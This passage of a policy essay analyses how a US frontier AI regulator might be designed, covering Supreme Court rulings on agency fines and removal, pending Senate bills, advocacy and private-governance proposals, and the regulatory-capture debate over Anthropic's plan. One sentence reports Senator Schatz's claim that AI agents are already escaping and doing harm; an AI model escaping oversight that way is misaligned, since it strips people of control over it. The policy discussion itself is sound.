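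This is an argument against provoking Washington, and only partly against order-making power. In June 2025 Canada dropped a digital services tax that Parliament had passed, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. A regulator that relies on courts can truthfully say that it doesn't control the judges, which makes its cases harder to trade away. But a foreign government can still press it not to bring a case, and few people would hear about a case that was never brought.

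### Two Supreme Court decisions

An American regulator would find it harder than the European Commission to impose fines itself. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, accused the hedge fund manager George Jarkesy of fraud, brought the case before an in-house judge and ordered him to pay $300,000. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that penalizing him without a jury trial violated the Seventh Amendment, which guarantees a jury in many civil cases. The Court reasoned that securities fraud closely resembles fraud claims that ordinary courts have long heard, and that courts, rather than agencies, traditionally imposed such penalties.

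The ruling still allows some agency fines. The Court left in place *Atlas Roofing* (1977), which had let OSHA, the workplace safety agency, fine employers without a jury because Congress had created new duties unlike any in the older law. A frontier AI agency might rely on that decision to fine a developer for a late incident report. Its case would be weaker for fining a developer that lied to the public about a safety test, since that looks much more like fraud.

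*Jarkesy* concerns monetary penalties. It does not prevent an agency from ordering a company to repeat a test or withdraw a model, because courts traditionally gave such orders without a jury. Congress could therefore let an AI regulator issue emergency orders and leave serious penalties to the courts. This would weaken deterrence only slightly, since Italy's experience suggests that a large fine will end up in court anyway. Meta's case in New Mexico also shows that juries are not necessarily more lenient than agencies.

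In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court made it easier for a president to fire the officials who run a regulator. By law, a president could remove a member of the Federal Trade Commission only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct. Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner, in March 2025 without accusing her of any of these. The Court had upheld that protection in 1935, but it sided with Trump. Congress can therefore no longer rely on such a clause to protect the head of an AI regulator who investigates a president's friends or refuses to investigate a president's critics.

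Together, the decisions make a court-based model more attractive but also less secure. Federal judges hold their jobs for life, so a company can refuse an unfair demand and get an independent decision. *Slaughter* makes that protection more valuable, and *Jarkesy* removes much of the advantage that an agency with its own fining powers would have had. But judges can rule only on cases that someone brings. If a president tells the regulator to leave a developer alone, neither court referral nor the power to issue orders would help.

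The best protection against presidential control of federal regulators is to let state attorneys general sue too, because they don't answer to the president and most of them are elected. Lau and colleagues report that in November, Democrats won attorney general offices from Republicans in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. A federal law that takes frontier AI cases away from the states would remove this protection just when federal regulators have become easier to control.

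### What senators have proposed

Senators Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim, all Democrats, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 in September, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. The bill would create an AI Safety Board inside the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that developers would have to give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

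Warner's earlier bill, introduced in July, required at least 21 days' access for the National Security Agency, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. The longer period gives evaluators more time but would create a queue of models. At Google DeepMind's release pace this autumn, the board would have three or four of that company's models at any one time, unless it exempted small upgrades.

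Schatz argues that companies should not regulate themselves when AI agents are already escaping and doing harm (Grube, 2026, *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*). On the Senate floor, he asked whether companies heading for some of the largest stock market listings in history would put safety ahead of their share price. On September 29, Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any senator can block. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected that the board and the department would have too much authority. He wanted a role for "independent judges".

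Cruz had been discussing another bill with the Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Ya Libnan, describes its main elements. The commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test its products. The negotiators were also considering giving federal courts a role when the government wanted to block a model. The same section would have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks, removing them as alternative enforcers in those areas.

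These talks had stalled by the end of September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said the work was continuing.

### Two plans from outside government

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes a strong regulator with tight limits. The rules would cover developers that train a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spend at least $100 million a year on training. Each developer would still write its own safety framework, but the government would set minimum standards for the framework, examine whether the developer followed it, and impose penalties. Updated standards could use different technical methods but could never allow a lower margin of safety.

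In an emergency, named senior officials could order a company to stop developing, using or selling a model. The order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. It would then remain in force for only a fixed period while the court considered the request. The government would need substantial evidence of severe harm that was present or imminent. A judge would be involved much earlier than under the FRONTIER Act, where a company could wait more than six weeks.

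ARI is less careful about ordinary disputes. If officials and a developer disagreed about whether a safeguard was good enough, the blueprint would require the developer to halt further development or deployment until they resolved the disagreement. In the invented complaint, this would have removed the company's reason to hold out from May to November. But an official could also stop a model indefinitely by continuing to disagree, because ARI sets no time limit on the halt. The 72-hour rule would be a sensible limit here too.

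The blueprint has several protections against capture. The government would do all the examinations at first, and private verifiers would join only once enough good ones existed. Developers' fees would go through a fund that the regulator runs, and no verifier could get more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. Both verifiers and government examiners would rotate and face limits on taking jobs at the companies they had examined. The system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, which would also give the companies a good opportunity to lobby against renewal.

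ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media, wrote to senators on September 16 to ask for standards that the government sets and can enforce, because companies decide how far their voluntary promises go.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, proposed almost the reverse in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A public commission would license private bodies to write safety standards and audit developers against them. Developers that chose to join and met the standards would be protected from lawsuits over harm other people caused by misusing their models. The protection would not cover reckless or deceitful behavior.

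A private body could withdraw a developer's protection, and the government could cancel the license of a body that ignored violations. Ball hoped that private bodies would have more expertise than a government department and adapt faster. In the invented complaint, the auditor could have withdrawn the company's certificate in May without going to court. How much the company would have cared depends on how likely it was to face an expensive lawsuit. If courts rarely hold developers responsible for what their customers do, the protection is worth little, and threatening to remove it puts little pressure on developers.

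ARI rejects the central bargain in Ball's plan. Under ARI's blueprint, passing an examination would never protect a developer from liability, and private verifiers would lose any protection of their own once the system relied mainly on them.

| Proposal | Who gives orders | Who can fine | When a judge decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warner, Schatz and Kim's bill | An AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department | Not specified in Roll Call's account | After the board has acted, under general administrative law |
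| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's talks | The commerce secretary, for information and audits | Not specified in the Reuters account | When the government wants to block a model, or when a company challenges the decision |
| ARI's blueprint | The government; named senior officials in an emergency | The government | When an emergency order is to last beyond 72 hours |
| Ball's private governance | No one; private bodies set conditions for a certificate | No one; the developer loses its protection | When an injured person sues |

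Under ARI's proposal, the government would issue the penalties, which would have to comply with *Jarkesy*. The examiners could probably still decide that a company had broken its framework, but a jury might have to agree on the more serious accusations before the company paid.

### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would give the government more power over his own company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he outlined a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories. It would let the government block risky training, well before a model was ready for sale. Amodei opposes a general pause, but he suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one.

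David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. He has made this accusation against Anthropic before. The accusation is that a leading company asks for rules it can easily afford, and the rules keep out competitors that can't. In September, when several AI executives were calling for regulation, Sacks told them to go ahead and be responsible, and to stop pretending they needed anyone's permission.

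Sacks is right that nothing prevents a company from testing its own models more carefully, but a company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. Han and colleagues describe this dilemma in their model of a race between developers. A company facing it might naturally ask for a rule that binds everyone, but so might a company seeking an advantage. Outsiders can't easily establish the motive, so it makes more sense to look at whom the rules would hurt.

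Mandatory assessments and resident evaluators cost roughly the same for any developer, so they burden small developers more. A threshold like ARI's would exempt start-ups but still cover a challenger that had just spent its first $100 million. If the waiting period begins when a company has built a much stronger model, it delays the leader first and gives the others time to catch up, but if every company has to wait at each step, it could help the leader keep its position. A legislator worried about capture should examine the waiting-period clause more closely than the audits.

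The White House preferred a voluntary agreement. On September 29, Trump and several technology executives signed a commitment that made each company responsible for developing its own technology safely, though they accepted that laws might make sense later. When reporters asked why the public should trust the companies to regulate themselves, Trump replied, "Because they're outstanding people", according to Roll Call.

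In January, Democrats will hold 56 of the Senate's 100 seats. They will need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require, and Trump has suggested that he would not sign new rules for AI. Josh Hawley, a Republican, already supports compulsory testing before release. Other Republicans may be more willing to support a bill that sends disputes to a judge than one that gives a new board the final decision.
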